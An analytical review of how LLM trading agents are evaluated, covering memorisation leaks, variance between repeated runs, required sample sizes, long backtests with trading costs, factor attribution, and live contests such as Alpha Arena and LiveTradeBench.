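None of these studies disputes that models remember markets, but they disagree about how much this helps them trade. Estimates range from no measurable benefit in Wang's forecasts to well over half of the return in *Profit Mirage*. The higher estimates come from weaker designs, which either lack a memory-free trader for comparison or suppress memory with a method that may itself harm performance. Benhenda's test, which includes memory-free traders, points to a smaller benefit.

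Some of the variation is probably real. GPT-4o either answered questions about growth after 2010 almost perfectly or mostly declined to answer, depending only on where an instruction appeared in the prompt. The task matters too. Benhenda's team had to choose among five famous stocks for a month at a time, and remembering that Nvidia had a good year is enough to do well at that. Wang's agents chose among 56 stocks every week using a long list of indicators, and nothing in their prompt called for recall. Wang warns that the same model might use its memory if an agent asked it different questions. Finding no sign of memory in one agent therefore doesn't rule it out in another agent built on the same model.

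Each decision by an agent team combines answers to many different questions. One role may get only price indicators, while another has to judge a named company's outlook, and the model's memory of what happened later can bias that judgment. As with a timing leak, the trader agent receives the judgment with no sign of where it came from. To find which roles are affected, a builder could repeat the backtest with the names hidden from one role at a time. Running the same comparison on months after the model's training cutoff would show how much the names matter when the model has no outcomes to remember.

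## How much results change when the same test is run again

A backtest without leaks can still produce a different return when rerun with the same configuration, prices and news. Some papers report a margin of error with their returns, but it may measure another kind of variation.

### Three kinds of variation

Day-to-day variability is how much a portfolio's return varies from one day to the next within a single run. The standard deviation in the Sharpe ratio measures this variability, which makes short records unreliable. Wang calculated a 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio of each of 26 runs, and the median width was 3.9.

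Xiao and colleagues ran one configuration of TradingAgents on Apple, Google and Amazon, and its returns were within four percentage points of each other. This shows how returns varied between stocks, but not how much the return on Apple would have changed if they had run the same test again.

To find out how much a return depends on the model's own randomness, researchers have to repeat the whole test and compare the final results.

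Xu and colleagues found papers that leave readers unsure which kind of variation is being reported. CryptoTrade, which presents an agent that trades cryptocurrencies, reports standard deviations of daily returns, which a reader could easily mistake for differences between runs. FinBen, a benchmark, reports an average return of 28.19% for GPT-4 with a 95% confidence interval, but doesn't make clear whether the interval covers different stocks, repeated runs or both. A team's interval could be narrow across repeated runs but very wide across stocks, or the reverse.

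### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of each next word. At a temperature of 0.7, the model sometimes picks a word with a lower score. At zero, it should always pick the word with the highest score and so give the same answer each time.

Running the same test again often doesn't give the same result. *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) gives two likely reasons but doesn't test them separately. One is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. If "buy" and "hold" have almost equal scores, that digit can decide which one the model picks. The other reason applies to models that consist of many smaller networks and send each piece of text to only a few of them. A tiny difference can send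 the text to different networks, which may produce a different answer.

One different answer can affect the rest of the run. Suppose that on 5 January one run puts all its money into Bitcoin and another stays in cash, and that both then answer "hold" every day for a month. Their holdings stay different all month even though every later answer is the same. If the prompt lists the account's positions, as Wang's does, the two runs also receive different prompts from then on. The run that owns Bitcoin may later sell it at a profit, which isn't an option for the run in cash.

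A team has more points than a single agent at which two runs can diverge. TradingAgents makes eleven model calls per decision. If each call had a 2% chance of differing in a way that mattered, about 20% of its decisions would contain at least one such call. When the bullish researcher opens with a different argument, the reply changes too, and the trader then reads a different debate. But a team may also dampen these differences, for instance if a manager weighs six reports and only one of them has changed. Wang tested single agents, as did Zhang and colleagues, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

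### Five runs on Bitcoin

Zhang and colleagues had six models from late 2025 trade Bitcoin once a day through 2025, without trading costs. Each day the model saw the last 30 days of prices and some common indicators, and answered "buy", "hold" or "sell". Buying put all the money into Bitcoin and selling took all of it out. Each model did five runs at temperature zero and five at 0.7. These are the results at zero:

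| Model | How often two runs chose the same action | Range of returns across five runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | −20% to +5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | not given |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | −40% to +10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | −30% to +10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | −40% to −10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% to 48% | about −50% to near zero |

The paper reports some of these figures differently elsewhere, giving 61% agreement for Gemini 3 Pro and an upper end of +40% for DeepSeek.

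The high agreement rates partly reflect how often the answer was "hold". If two runs each answered "hold" 80% of the time at random and split the rest evenly between "buy" and "sell", they would agree on 66% of days by chance. GPT-5.2 answered "hold" on more than 80% of days, so its 88% agreement rate is only moderately better than chance.

Raising the temperature to 0.7 cut DeepSeek's agreement between runs to 68% but hardly changed GPT-5.2's. Yet DeepSeek's returns varied less at 0.7, ranging from −10% to −30%. So setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a trading test repeatable, and researchers can't judge how repeatable the returns are from how often the decisions match.

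Zhang and colleagues also write that a model trading directly can score Sharpe ratios from −1 to +2 on the same data. They give no source for that range, and the ratios in their own test were mostly negative. Grok's ranged from −2.11 to +0.23 over ten runs. A spread of about 3 is still plausible, because the Sharpe ratios of ten traders with no skill and unrelated holdings would span about 3 units on average over a year.

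The test's design makes returns vary more between runs than they would for most teams. The test uses one asset and allows no partial positions, so a single changed answer moves the whole portfolio. An agent that divides its money among ten stocks would usually gain or lose less from one changed decision.

### Writing the strategy once

Zhang and colleagues conclude that having models trade directly is a poor way to compare them. They propose a test in which a model instead reads a request in plain English and writes a trading strategy as a short program. A simulator runs the program on daily prices from 2021 to 2025 for Bitcoin, Ether and five American technology stocks. The same program always makes the same trades, so the model's randomness can affect the results only when it writes the program.

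One study used 633 requests collected from sources such as brokers' research reports and 270 more generated by a model. Six models answered every request five times, and they answered the generated requests at temperatures of both zero and 0.7. On the generated requests, no model's average Sharpe ratio differed by more than 0.008 between the two settings. On the collected requests, five answers to the same request typically varied about a tenth as much as answers to different requests.

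This is a large improvement in repeatability, but a smaller one than the comparison with the Bitcoin test suggests. The averages cover hundreds of requests and seven assets, so differences between individual programs largely cancel out, whereas each Bitcoin run covered one account over one year. A third of the generated requests also specify every rule, such as buying when a certain indicator falls below 30, so the model has little to vary.

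The new test also no longer measures much of what builders claim for their teams. The programs can use only prices, trading volumes and indicators calculated from them, so no agent reads the news or reconsiders a position when something unexpected happens. A team could write a program together, but the result would show how well its agents draft a rule and would not reflect their daily discussions about what to buy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two tests measure different abilities.

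### Two seeds, 5.2 points apart

Wang had the models trade directly, deciding once a week, and measured how much the runs differed. Each run had a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in the test's own code, such as which alias each stock gets in the blind runs. Three of the six models traded every period with three seeds. Across 54 pairs of runs that differed only in their seed, the two runs ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

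Wang also repeated 24 runs with the same seed, and the repeats ended 5.4 points from the originals on average. The code had changed slightly in between, which may explain part of that gap. But new aliases evidently add little to the variation that comes from running the model again.

GPT-5.6 Luna's six blind runs in 2026 returned 1.5%, 6.1%, 7.3%, 7.4%, 8.6% and 16.1%. The lowest and highest returns came from the same seed. The S&P 500 fund gained 12.1%, and the six runs trailed it by more than four points on average. A builder who had done only the 16.1% run would have reported beating the market by four points.

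Runs can differ a lot even when an agent hardly trades. The small Llama model's three blind runs for 2020 returned 2.3%, 8.0% and 21.4%, with only 1, 20 and 5 trades respectively. With so few trades, the result depends on which stocks the model happens to pick.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a builder wants to know whether a team earns more than a single-agent baseline. The number of runs needed depends on the standard deviation σ of the returns across runs. If these returns follow a bell curve, two independent runs differ on average by

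$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

Wang's average difference of 5.2 points therefore implies a σ of about 4.6 points.

Variation between runs makes Wang's 2026 ranking of the models look doubtful. The best average return was 8.7 points above the worst. If six equally good models each did one run, the best would beat the worst by an average of 11.7 points through chance alone. Some of Wang's averages cover several runs, which should narrow the gap expected from chance, but the best one, 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes from a single run.

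Now suppose the team's true advantage is *d* = 3 points. The builder wants an 80% chance of detecting it, using a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The number of runs needed for the team, and again for the baseline, is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{2\times 7.85\times 4.6^2}{3^2} \approx 37$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting an advantage of 5 points would take about 14 runs on each side, and detecting one of 1 point would take more than 330. With five runs on each side, the builder could reliably detect only an advantage of about 8 points or more.

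The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the team's returns vary as much as the baseline's. The 4.6-point standard deviation comes from single agents making weekly decisions over about a year, and a team might be more or less consistent. If the team's standard deviation were twice as large, each side would need about 93 runs. Pairing runs that share a seed can sometimes reduce the number needed, but it would help little here because Wang's repeats with the same seed differed as much as runs with different seeds.

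Many builders could afford 37 runs. A team that decides on each of 250 trading days would make 9,250 decisions across those runs, which would cost roughly $4,600 to $18,500 at the prices Nguyen and Pham estimate. In a live test such as LiveMACE, however, all 37 copies of the team would have to trade at the same time.

### More runs of the same year

The 37 runs could show fairly precisely whether the team beat the baseline in that year, but not whether it would do so in another year, because all of them would use the same prices.

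In Wang's blind runs, GPT-5.6 Luna earned on average 1.5 points more than Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026 and 4.7 points more in 2022, but 12.8 points less in 2020. Each average covers four or six runs, so the models' randomness is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. Repeating the test only on 2022 could have made a builder very confident in a ranking that was wrong for 2020.

*FactorBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that search for stock-picking signals, runs each automated method with three seeds in five stock markets and reports variation between seeds separately from variation between markets. For portfolios that only bought stocks, Sharpe ratios often varied more between markets than between methods. When the portfolios also sold stocks short, every method had a positive ratio on large American stocks, but several had negative ratios in Hong Kong, mainland China or Britain.

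Repeating a test reduces the error from the model's randomness, but reducing the error from testing in only one period or market requires more periods or markets. Suppose a team's true advantage over the baseline varies between years with a standard deviation of 5 points. After 37 runs each of the team and the baseline in a single year, the estimate of the team's long-run advantage would have a standard error of about 5.1 points. Unlimited runs in that year would lower it only to 5. Dividing the same 37 runs among three unrelated years would lower it to about 3.1 with the same number of model calls.

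## Re-tests over longer periods, with costs and market exposure taken out

An agent can look good in a short test even if it would do badly in most other years. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, list the test periods of seven earlier systems, which run from three months to two years. Their own test, FINSABER, first appeared in May 2025 and covers the twenty years from 2004 to 2023.

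### Twenty years of American stocks

FINSABER works in two stages, which prevents bias towards companies that later prospered. At the start of each year, a selection rule picks stocks from the S&P 500 as it stood on that date, including companies that later went bankrupt or were delisted. One rule picks five stocks at random, another picks recent winners, a third picks the least volatile stocks, and the last uses FinCon's formula, which favours stocks with a high Sharpe ratio and a low correlation with other stocks. An agent then trades each chosen stock separately for a year, and can own the stock or hold cash but can't sell short. Over the twenty years, the random rule picked 91 different companies.

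Li and colleagues tested FinMem and FinAgent this way, both running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They left out FinCon because its builders had not published the code. For comparison they ran a dozen conventional strategies, including ARIMA, a statistical formula from the 1970s that forecasts a price from its recent values. These are the averages over all stocks and years:

| Strategy | Random stocks, yearly return | Sharpe ratio | Recent winners, yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
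|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and holding | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

FinAgent had the highest return on recent winners, but a low Sharpe ratio. A few very large gains probably raised its average return without raising its average Sharpe ratio much. Its alpha on those stocks was 6.6% a year, which is not distinguishable from zero, and FinMem's alpha was negative. GPT-4o-mini's training data probably covered most of these years. Any effect from this should have helped the agents, so it can't explain why they did badly.

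Li and colleagues also sorted the years by the return of the S&P 500. In years when the index gained at least 20%, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, against 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. In years when it fell by at least 20%, the ratios were −0.28 for buying and holding, −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem. They conclude that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.

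There is good evidence that the agents are cautious in rising markets. The claim about falling markets rests on a single year, 2008, because the index fell by slightly less than 20% in 2022. I also doubt that "aggressive" is the right word, since an agent that can't borrow never holds more of a stock than someone who buys it and keeps it. Bad timing, such as buying back just before another fall, is a more likely cause.

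### FinMem on Microsoft

Before the long test, Li and colleagues reran FinMem on its original dates, from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023:

| Stock | Buying and holding | FinMem as first reported | Rerun on GPT-4o-mini | Rerun on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% |
| Netflix | 43.1% | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% |
| Microsoft | 21.2% | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% |

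All eight reruns earned less than the published figure. They aren't exact reproductions, because the original used GPT-4 Turbo. Still, lower returns would be expected if FinMem's builders had chosen a model and risk settings that happened to do well in those months.

The sharpest reversal is for Microsoft. Li and colleagues contrast FinMem's reported gain of 23.3% with a loss of 22.0% from 5 October 2022 to 10 June 2023, and present this as evidence that extending a test by two months can reverse its result. Microsoft's shares gained 32.6% over that longer period. But the loss figure comes from the FinCon paper, not a FINSABER run. FinCon's developers had tested FinMem as a rival to their own system.

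The extra two months can't explain the reversal by themselves. A portfolio that was up 23.3% on 10 April would have had to fall by 37% to be down 22.0% in June, and the maximum drawdown in the losing run was only 29.4%. The two runs must therefore have diverged before the original period ended, which different settings, different inputs or the model's randomness could have caused. The reversal is good evidence that FinMem's return on Microsoft was fragile, but it is weak evidence about the effect of running a test for longer.

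### What trading costs take away

FINSABER's agents fell behind even though the simulator charged them little to trade. The broker's commission was about half a cent per share, with a minimum of 99 cents, or about 1 basis point on a $10,000 order. Xu and colleagues point out that real traders also pay the gap between buying and selling prices, move the price with large orders, and sometimes fail to get an order filled.

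The yearly cost depends on how often the portfolio turns over:

$$\text{cost per year} \approx \text{turnovers per year}\times\text{cost of buying and selling again}$$

If replacing a portfolio costs 10 to 20 basis points, doing so on each of 250 trading days costs 25 to 50 percentage points a year, as Nguyen and Pham estimated. With compounding, a portfolio that would otherwise have stayed level loses 22% to 39% of its value. Replacing the portfolio once a week costs 5 to 10 points a year, and once a month costs 1.2 to 2.4.

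Ye, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Illusion*, reran TradingAgents and measured a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after them. If the portfolio's annual volatility were 20%, that difference would mean costs of about 4 percentage points a year. The original ratios ranged from 5.60 to 8.21, so almost all of the drop to 0.22 came before costs were deducted. The finance blog harbourfrontquant, in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, quotes Ye and colleagues' conclusion that public evidence isn't yet enough to separate an ability to predict prices from the effects of leaks, missing costs and short samples.

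A strategy can still perform well after trading costs. In *AEL* (2026), an agent can reallocate its portfolio four times a day. Its Sharpe ratio fell by about 0.8 as the assumed cost rose from zero to 20 basis points, but stayed above 1.3. *AEL* applied these costs to the recorded trades afterwards. The agent might have traded differently if it had seen costs reduce its balance, so rerunning it with costs included would be a better test.

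Leaving out costs can also change which system ranks first. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) notes that costs lower some strategies' returns more than others', because some strategies trade far more. In FINSABER, commissions weighed five to nine times as heavily on FinMem as on FinAgent.

### Paying for the model

Model calls also cost money. Xia and colleagues estimate the yearly cost by multiplying trading days, calls per day and the price per call. Nguyen and Pham estimate that a seven-agent team costs $0.50 to $2 per daily decision, which comes to $125 to $500 a year. That reduces the annual return by at most half a percentage point on a $100,000 account, but by 2.5 to 10 points on a $5,000 account.

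The bill grows quickly if the team considers each stock separately, as TradingAgents does. Covering fifty stocks a day at the same price would cost $6,250 to $25,000 a year, or 6 to 25 percent of the $100,000 account. *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether trading systems earn enough to cover such costs. A team should be compared with a single agent that makes fewer calls. In one part of FINSABER, the calls cost $198 for FinAgent and $32 for FinMem on the same stocks and dates.

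### How much of the return came from the market

Wang used the four-term regression described earlier to examine where the returns came from in the 91 single-agent runs on rta-bench-1. No run had a significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

In the median run, the four exposures accounted for 78% of the return when gains and losses were both counted as positive amounts. For example, if market exposure added 6 points to a run's return, a lean away from growth stocks subtracted 1, and alpha subtracted 2, the return would be 3 points. The gains and losses would add up to 9 points, and exposures would account for 7 of them, or 78%.

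A simple trend-following rule based on moving averages made 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than any agent made in either year. In the falling market of 2022, the rule lost 5.9%, and five of the six models had better average returns. It was also the best of five fixed rules that Wang tried. In 2026, four of the models earned more on average than any of the other four rules, so a different choice of rule would have made the agents look better.

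Instructions about risk mostly changed how much stock the agents held. In a pilot with three models, adding four risk rules to the prompt raised returns by 7.3 points on average, with improvements in eight of nine pairs of runs. When Wang repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna and two seeds per period, the same rules lowered returns by 7.5 points. The intervals for both estimates include zero. A plain instruction to keep 30% of the money in cash reduced the maximum drawdown by 12.7 points, compared with 8.0 for the four rules. A comparison with a fixed share of cash is therefore needed before crediting a team's risk manager with a small drawdown.

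*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) describes a similar pattern around earnings announcements. A small Llama model bought before at least 589 of 598 announcements. Compared with always buying, an agent that worked through each decision in several steps had an alpha between 12.6 basis points lower and 2.9 basis points higher per announcement. Four of 34 agent variants had an alpha at least two standard errors from zero, and all four were given the real company names.

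### Random stocks and the wrong news

Wang also judged the agents' individual trades, which provide a much larger sample than their yearly returns. Over the five days after each of 9,101 buys and sells, the agents' choices did 0.10% worse than the S&P 500 fund on average, a difference that chance could explain. About half of the choices did better than the fund. The stocks the agents sold went on to beat the fund by 0.32%, so the agents tended to sell too early.

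To see what luck would have earned, Wang replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector, kept the day and the direction, and repeated this 1,000 times. A run without skill should beat half of these random versions on average, and the agents' runs beat 54%. Seven of the 91 runs landed in the top 5% and almost as many, six, in the bottom 5%. Because the random stocks came from the same list of 56 companies, this test also removes the advantage of trading companies that are large today.

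The agents used the news. All five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy stocks with good headlines, and the agents gave news as the reason for 29% of decisions. But good headlines had almost no relation to returns over the following week, with a rank correlation of 0.004.

Removing the headlines hardly changed the two models' returns, as the test of early headlines had already suggested. Wang then gave each stock the headlines of another company. If reading the news helped the agents choose, the wrong news should have lowered their returns. The change was −2.2 points, with an interval from −5.3 to +1.1. Correct news could add a few points, but the test does not clearly show that it adds anything. Bad headlines did not protect the agents from losses either. The agents sold 31.4% of the holdings that had received bad news, and 31.2% when Wang hid that news from them.

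These results give reason to doubt the value of a dedicated news analyst, but they don't settle whether one is useful. The agents traded large, closely watched companies at the next day's open, when prices already reflected most of the news. A news analyst might be more useful to a team that trades faster or trades small companies.

### The same question on Chinese stocks

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a stronger setup than Wang's. Their benchmark, KTD-Fin, lets each agent research stocks with six tools before it trades members of the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in mainland China. The agents see prices and trading volumes but no news, and the benchmark hides names and dates. It charges 5 basis points to buy and 15 to sell.

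From January 2024 to 10 April 2026, the index gained 36.9%. Five of the ten models beat it when judged by their median run, led by Qwen3.6-Plus with 85.3%. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues fitted a regression across all the stocks on each day:

$$r_{i,t} = f_t + \sum_k x_{i,k,t-1}\,\lambda_{k,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here *r* is the return of stock *i* on day *t*, and *f* is the part common to all stocks. Each *x* measures how strongly the stock shows one of nine styles, such as recent gains or large price swings, and *λ* is what that style earned on the day. The remainder, *ε*, belongs to the individual stock. Multiplying the remainders by the agent's holdings and adding them up gives its return from selection. The table shows five of the models, with contributions in percentage points averaged over runs:

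| Model | Common return | Styles | Selection | Total | Portfolio turnovers per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 | 51.8 | 32 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 70.3 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 36.9 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 | 23.4 | 101 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 | 85 |

Every model gained from the common return and from styles, but nine of the ten lost on selection. GPT-5.5 had a median return of 61.3% but an average of 36.9%, so its runs must have differed widely.

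The breakdown is a demanding test of skill because Zhu and colleagues built the nine styles from prices and volumes, the only market data the agents had. If an agent deliberately and correctly bet on recent winners, its gains would count as style, not selection. That could explain why no model did much better than zero, but it can't explain losses of 40 or 80 points.

Trading costs might explain part of those losses. The four models with the worst selection were also the four that traded most. At KTD-Fin's charges, turning over a portfolio 100 times a year costs 10 to 20 points, depending on whether a sale and the purchase that replaces it count as one turnover or two. If the total returns are net of costs, the regression would attribute much of that expense to selection.

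### What these tests could have missed

An agent's builder could fairly object that a year of data is too short to detect a modest alpha. The standard error of alpha in one of Wang's runs was about 7.2% a year. An agent with a true alpha of 3% a year, which most fund managers would be glad to have, would show a statistically significant alpha in only about 7% of such runs. It would take about 23 years of returns for an alpha of that size to be two standard errors above zero.

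Wang's average over all 91 runs is more informative, since the top of its interval is barely above zero. But the interval is calculated as if the 18 combinations of model and period were independent. The six models traded the same stocks in the same three periods, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. One good model could also go unnoticed in an average that includes several poor ones.

The choice of agents also limits the results. Wang used small and mid-size models that made one call per decision, and FINSABER used GPT-4o-mini. KTD-Fin partly addresses this limit by giving tools to stronger models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but they worked alone and without news. Of these re-tests, only Ye and colleagues' rerun of TradingAgents used a full team of analysts, traders and risk managers. Wang adds that an agent with private data or its own tested signal would be a different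 system and might do better.

BlindTrade, the team of four agents that trades stocks under code names, is a possible counterexample. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* reports an average Sharpe ratio of 1.40 from January to 1 August 2025, with a spread of 0.22 across 20 seeds. The ratio varied little between seeds, but its standard error is still about 1.3 because the test covers only seven months. In a longer test covering 2024 and 2025, the team did well in turbulent markets, but its alpha shrank when prices rose steadily.

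## Tests on days after training ended, and live trading

A model can't have memorized events from after its training data ended. Some researchers therefore test agents on a replay of recent months that came after that point. Others have agents trade live, so that each decision comes before its outcome. Live trading rules out memory leaks and also timing leaks, which can still occur in a replay.

A replay's protection against memory leaks doesn't last. Xu and colleagues point out that a training cutoff is only what the developer states, and that each new model has a later cutoff. A test on spring 2025 was free of these leaks for models whose training data ended before then. But OpenAI gives February 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-5.6 Luna, so that model may have read what markets did that spring.

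### Four months of 2025

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replayed the 82 trading days from 3 March to 30 June 2025. Each of 13 models traded as a single agent, starting with $100,000 in cash and choosing among 20 large companies from the Dow Jones index. Every morning the agent reviewed all 20 stocks with up to five recent news articles on each, called up financial figures for the ones it chose to study, and then raised, lowered or kept each holding. The test ran each model three times and charged no trading costs.

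According to the paper's abstract, most models struggled to beat an equal holding of the 20 stocks, but the results table shows that eight of the 13 beat it. The equal holding returned 0.4%. The models' average returns ranged from −2.8% for GPT-OSS-20B to 2.5% for a version of Qwen3 that reasons at length, with GPT-5 at 0.3%.

The leads are small. Kimi-K2, which ranked first when Chen and colleagues combined return with two measures of risk, made 1.9%, 1.5 points more than holding. Its three runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so their average has a standard error of about one point, and the lead could easily be chance. Some other models varied less between runs, but even a two-point lead disappears if the agent replaces its whole portfolio ten to twenty times in those four months, at a cost of 10 to 20 basis points each time.

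All 13 models had a smaller maximum drawdown than holding did, and Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can manage risk in a falling market. But in their own comparison of two other periods, every agent did worse than holding from January to April 2025, when the market fell, and better from May to August, when it rose. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place in the first period to first in the second.

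The list of stocks an agent could trade affected its return more than the model did. Kimi-K2 lost 4.6% with five stocks, gained 3.2% with ten and 1.9% with twenty, and lost 0.5% with thirty. Those returns span 7.8 percentage points, compared with 5.3 between the best and worst of the 13 models. Chen and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that agents struggle with larger portfolios. But they don't give the return from holding each list, and the five-stock list may simply have done badly.

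### Fifty days with simulated money

Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, had 21 models trade live from 18 August to 24 October 2025, about 50 trading days. Each model managed one portfolio of 15 large American stocks and cash, and another of bets on Polymarket. Polymarket is a prediction market, in which a contract pays out if some event happens, so its price works as a probability. The agents set the share of money in each asset and couldn't sell short. The money was simulated, and trades cost nothing. These are five of the 21 results:

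| Model | Return on stocks | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.3% | −33.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.3% | −24.0% |
| Grok 4 | 4.3% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 1.8% | −57.6% |

All 21 models made money on stocks, but the results table doesn't show the return from buying and holding the 15 stocks, so the gains may have come from a rise in the market. The highest Sharpe ratio was 2.64. Over 50 days the standard error is about 2.2, so even that ratio is not clearly different from zero. On Polymarket only four models made money, and the median model lost 22%. Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices would have increased these losses.

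Yu and colleagues also compared the returns with scores from LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The rank correlation was 0.05 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket, and they conclude that general ability doesn't carry over to trading. With only 21 models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Even if better models did trade better, one would expect a weak correlation, because luck over 50 days would change the models' ranking.

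To check whether the agents were guessing at random, Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns using holdings the agents had chosen days earlier. Old holdings should do worse if the agents respond usefully to new information. On Polymarket, the delay lowered returns by about two percentage points. In stocks, longer delays also lowered returns, but a two-day delay raised them by 0.03 points. The stock results are therefore weak evidence that daily decisions helped, especially since changing holdings was free.

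Several other live tests work similarly. Wang notes that AI-Trader, from December 2025, and Agent Market Arena stream prices and news to the models as they appear. DeepFund divides the work among several agents that use real-time data, but it leaves out fees. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that began on 19 November 2025, in which agents with $10,000 of simulated money traded American stocks and funds every hour.

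### Alpha Arena

The startup Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a public contest in which agents trade with real money, so they pay real fees and trade against real people. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, in which six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts follow a coin's price, have no end date and allow leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money behind it. Every two to three minutes, each model received prices, indicators and the state of its account, but no news. Nof1 deliberately left out tools and teams of agents.

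The season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* and Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* agree on the two models that made money but give different figures for the other four:

| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Final balance, Benzinga |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
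| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

By either count, the six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their money. Trading costs contributed to the loss. Nof1 found in early runs that agents traded too often and took small gains that fees wiped out. Gemini made 238 trades in the season, and Claude made 38.

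One of Claude's trades shows how much a single bet could affect its returns. On 19 October, Claude bought about $67,000 worth of Bitcoin with an account of about $10,300. The next day, Bitcoin had risen 2.8% and reached the price at which Claude had chosen to sell, for a gain of roughly $1,800 before fees. Shortly before the sale, the account was up 23% since the start, slightly more than Qwen3 Max's winning gain at the end of the season. Two weeks later, Claude had lost between 31% and 42% of its starting money.

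Nof1 warned in advance that early successes might be luck and that one run wouldn't be enough to identify the best model. It lists a short test, small samples and a possible bias from the prompt among the season's flaws. In trial runs, seemingly trivial changes to the prompt greatly affected how the models traded. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from 17 days of round-the-clock trading has a standard error of about 4.6, so the season was too short to distinguish a brilliant trader from a poor one.

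Nof1 then moved to American technology stocks, running four two-week contests with eight models. According to a Bloomberg article reprinted by ThinkAdvisor (2026), the models made a profit in only six of 32 results and lost about a third of the money overall. These results are not independent, since the models traded similar stocks at the same time. One contest also called for high leverage, which makes large losses more likely.

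In May 2026 Nof1 was preparing what it called season two, which would give the models web search, more data and more time to think. A Chinese article from late November, 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), refers to two seasons of Alpha Arena. The second may be the stock contests.

Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that models can't really make money by themselves and need sophisticated software and data around them. The losses in Alpha Arena fit this view, but Nof1 also has a commercial interest in it, because its business is a system for building trading agents.

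Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, looked at 11 trading arenas. At least one model made money in each, but the median model made money in only two. Moran thinks the same agents would do better inside a top hedge fund, with private research and better execution. The best systems may also never enter a public contest. These objections limit what we can conclude from the losses about trading agents in general, but they don't make the contest winners any more likely to be skilled.

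### Thousands of agents with their users' money

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two much larger groups of agents in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. The researchers belong to DX Research Group, which built and ran both systems, so this is the operator's own account. They report heavy losses and list three earlier findings they have withdrawn, which makes the account more believable. Outsiders can't check the second group's raw records, which are private because they identify users.

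In the first group, 3,505 agents traded real money for 21 days, from 26 February to 18 March 2026. They all ran on the same Qwen3 model and traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that usually have no business behind them and whose prices depend mainly on popularity. The median account ended with 49% of its starting money, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit.

Much of this loss may come from the platform's fee of 2.3% per trade. Trading a whole account 30 times would halve it even if prices never moved. The agents took about 300,000 actions on the blockchain, or about 86 each, though many probably involved only part of an account. The rules also eliminated the weakest coin from time to time. Together, users withdrew 92% of the currency they deposited, so the larger accounts probably lost much less than the median one or hardly traded.

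The second group ran from 8 June to 15 August 2026, with 91 to 117 agents active at a time. They traded about 100 perpetual futures at live prices. Most had $10,000 each in simulated money, though a few users put in real money. By 26 July the agents had lost $217,000 in total, and they would still have lost $148,000 without fees.

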